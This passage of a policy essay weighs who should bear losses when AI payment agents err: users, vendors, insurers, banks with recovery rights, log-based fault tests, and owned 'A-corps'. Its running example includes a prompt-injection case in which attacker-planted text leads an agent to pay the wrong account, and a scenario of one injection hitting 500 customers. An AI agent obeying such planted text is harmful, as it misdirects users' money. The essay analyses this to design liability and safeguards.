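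Vendors that face heavy losses may remove payment features. That is the right outcome if losses and safeguards cost 1.30 per approval and users value the convenience at only 1. But in the roof example, a vendor that bore every loss would need to charge 4.80 per approval, even though the cost would be only 1.50 if users checked. A user who valued the feature at 3 would lose it because the law had put the loss on the wrong party.

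Banks face a similar choice when they have to refund payments that other companies' agents arrange. They bear the losses but gain little from the agent, so blocking it is often their cheapest precaution. Blocking protects customers from unsafe agents but also keeps them from using safe ones. If banks could recover the cost of refunds from the agents' vendors, they would have less reason to block every outside agent and more reason to identify the unsafe ones.

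### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance spreads losses and can also reward precautions. Yao suggests insurers could charge less for agents with spending limits and good records, and more for agents with few restrictions. He warns that insurance creates a moral hazard of its own unless the insured party's liability still depends on taking precautions. Some insurers have excluded AI losses from their general business policies, while others sell separate cover. HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026.

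Losses that happen at the same time are hard to insure. Anderson and Moore make this point about viruses and flaws in widely used software. If the same planted text manipulated a vendor's agent for 500 customers in one day, the loss would be 5 million, equal to the losses from 100 ordinary months without a safeguard in the original example. Several vendors may also build their agents on the same model and so share its weaknesses. An insurer would have to charge high premiums, limit its cover or exclude such attacks.

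If insurers exclude losses from approvals obtained by deception, a deceived householder may not get her money back even when the vendor is liable, because a small vendor could owe far more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers were willing to sell it, perhaps with a public fund covering the largest losses. The fund would need to charge careless vendors more, or they would have little reason to improve.

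### Making the user pay

A user-pays rule is easy to apply, and nobody gains by making a false claim. The user chose the agent and decides what it may do. She may also be the only person who can check lies about her own affairs, such as the one in version B. Similar reasoning underlies the American banks' 2026 terms, which make customers responsible for outside agents.

But in versions A, C and D, the party that could most easily prevent the loss would pay nothing. Users cannot make up for this by choosing safer agents if they cannot tell which ones are safer. The rule also spreads losses badly, since one family loses 10,000 while thousands of other users lose nothing.

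### Making the vendor pay strictly

According to Yao, the law professor David Vladeck has argued that strict liability may be the only stable rule for advanced AI. Under strict liability, the householder does not have to prove what careful engineering would have looked like. The vendor also has more reason to look for safeguards that no court has thought of.

Strict liability gives the vendor too much responsibility if it covers every lie that passes through the agent, because a software company cannot, for example, inspect a roof to check a claim about it. A narrower rule would make the vendor strictly liable when the approval card does not match the payment or hides the recipient, as in versions C and D. Version A is less clear, because the attacker caused the false description. But the vendor can restrict payments to new accounts and the householder cannot see the manipulation, so the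 vendor will usually be the least-cost avoider there too.

Even a narrow strict rule could keep small vendors out of the market and reduce competition if they had to prove that they could pay large claims. But if a small vendor sells payment agents without the means to cover the agents' mistakes, its customers unknowingly bear the risk of those losses.

### Refunding first and recovering later

Under this approach, the bank refunds the householder quickly and then claims the money from whoever should ultimately bear the loss, so she does not need to investigate software or wait for a trial. A bank with many similar claims can compare them, notice that they come from one agent, and afford to sue. In the original example, the vendor would install its safeguard even if banks recovered only a tenth of the losses from the vendor.

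In Britain, a scam victim's bank already splits the refund with the bank that received the money. Braithwaite (2024), in *'Authorized push payment' bank fraud*, finds this scheme valuable but its coverage problematic, and calls for a more coordinated response to fraud. Henry, in *Time to rebalance the burden*, argues that the scheme focuses on banks, which are often the last line of defence against a scam rather than its source. She wants social media platforms to share the cost, and the same argument applies to AI vendors.

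She objects to the final cost, and giving banks a right to recover from vendors would largely answer that objection. Without that right, refunds give the bank a reason to block agents but give the vendor no direct reason to improve them. The law would also have to override liability caps in the vendor's contract with the user, or a bank suing in the user's place might recover only 240. A refund scheme should exclude most ordinary disputes with suppliers, because the householder can judge her roof better than the bank can.

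### Reading fault from the record

Yao would have courts examine the agent's interaction log, a timestamped record of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the user approved. A court would put four questions to the log about the harmful step:

- Did the user set a goal?
- Does a chain of smaller steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions?
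- Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation, for example one that nobody could reverse?

Yao would hold the developer strictly liable if the harmful step was unconnected to the user's goal. If the agent was pursuing her goal by a method she had not authorised, he would compare her to someone who hires an independent contractor, as he does with Heyneman.

This test would be difficult to apply to Version A. The householder set a goal of paying her builder, the agent had permission to make payments, and the log would show that she confirmed. A court would also have to ask whether the description she confirmed was true. The log might show that the attacker's text entered the agent's instructions, but only if the vendor had recorded what the agent read.

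Yao would count missing or selective records against a vendor that controlled the log, but an apparently complete log can be unreliable too. Anderson describes a British policeman, John Munden, whose bank had him prosecuted for attempted fraud after he complained about six cash withdrawals totalling £460. The bank's technical witness, who had designed the system, insisted that software errors could not cause disputed withdrawals. The court convicted Munden even though the witness had only looked through the computer's logs and the bank had left another 150 to 200 disputed transactions uninvestigated.

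Anderson advises designing any system that will provide evidence on the assumption that a hostile expert will examine it in detail. That would make logs more reliable but raise the cost of using them. Two experts could easily charge more than 10,000 to argue about one payment, so logs are better suited to a bank's claim over hundreds of refunds, or to a regulator's investigation, than to a single householder's lawsuit. Yao notes that nobody has tested his framework against the outcomes of real cases, and that users might click through his confirmation steps out of habit.

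### Giving the agent's business its own assets

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a more radical proposal in *How to Count AIs*. They would create "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and appear in court. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, so a merchant could identify the A-corp behind an order and trace its human owners.

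Arbel and colleagues want the certificate to connect each action to a person, even if dozens of copies of an agent had worked on it. They also want the A-corp's property to give the AI systems running it something to lose. These systems need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the threat of damages should lead them to take care. A-corps that shared control with unreliable agents would waste their resources and eventually fail.

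The proposal would let the builders' merchant check, before delivering roof tiles, whether the buyer had enough money to cover a dispute. It would help the householder less. If a vendor's A-corp held 2,000 and lost her 10,000, she would still be 8,000 short unless she could also recover from its owners. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so fault would again be in dispute. The law could require every A-corp to hold minimum assets or insurance, but insurers would be as wary of widespread attacks on A-corps as of attacks on vendors.

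It is also uncertain how well the incentives would work against prompt injection. The manipulated agent in version A may be trying to serve the householder and, in effect, believe it is paying her builder. The threat of damages helps only if it leads the A-corp to check account numbers before paying. A manipulated agent could still present a valid certificate. If careless A-corps disappear only when they run out of money, some of their victims will go uncompensated.
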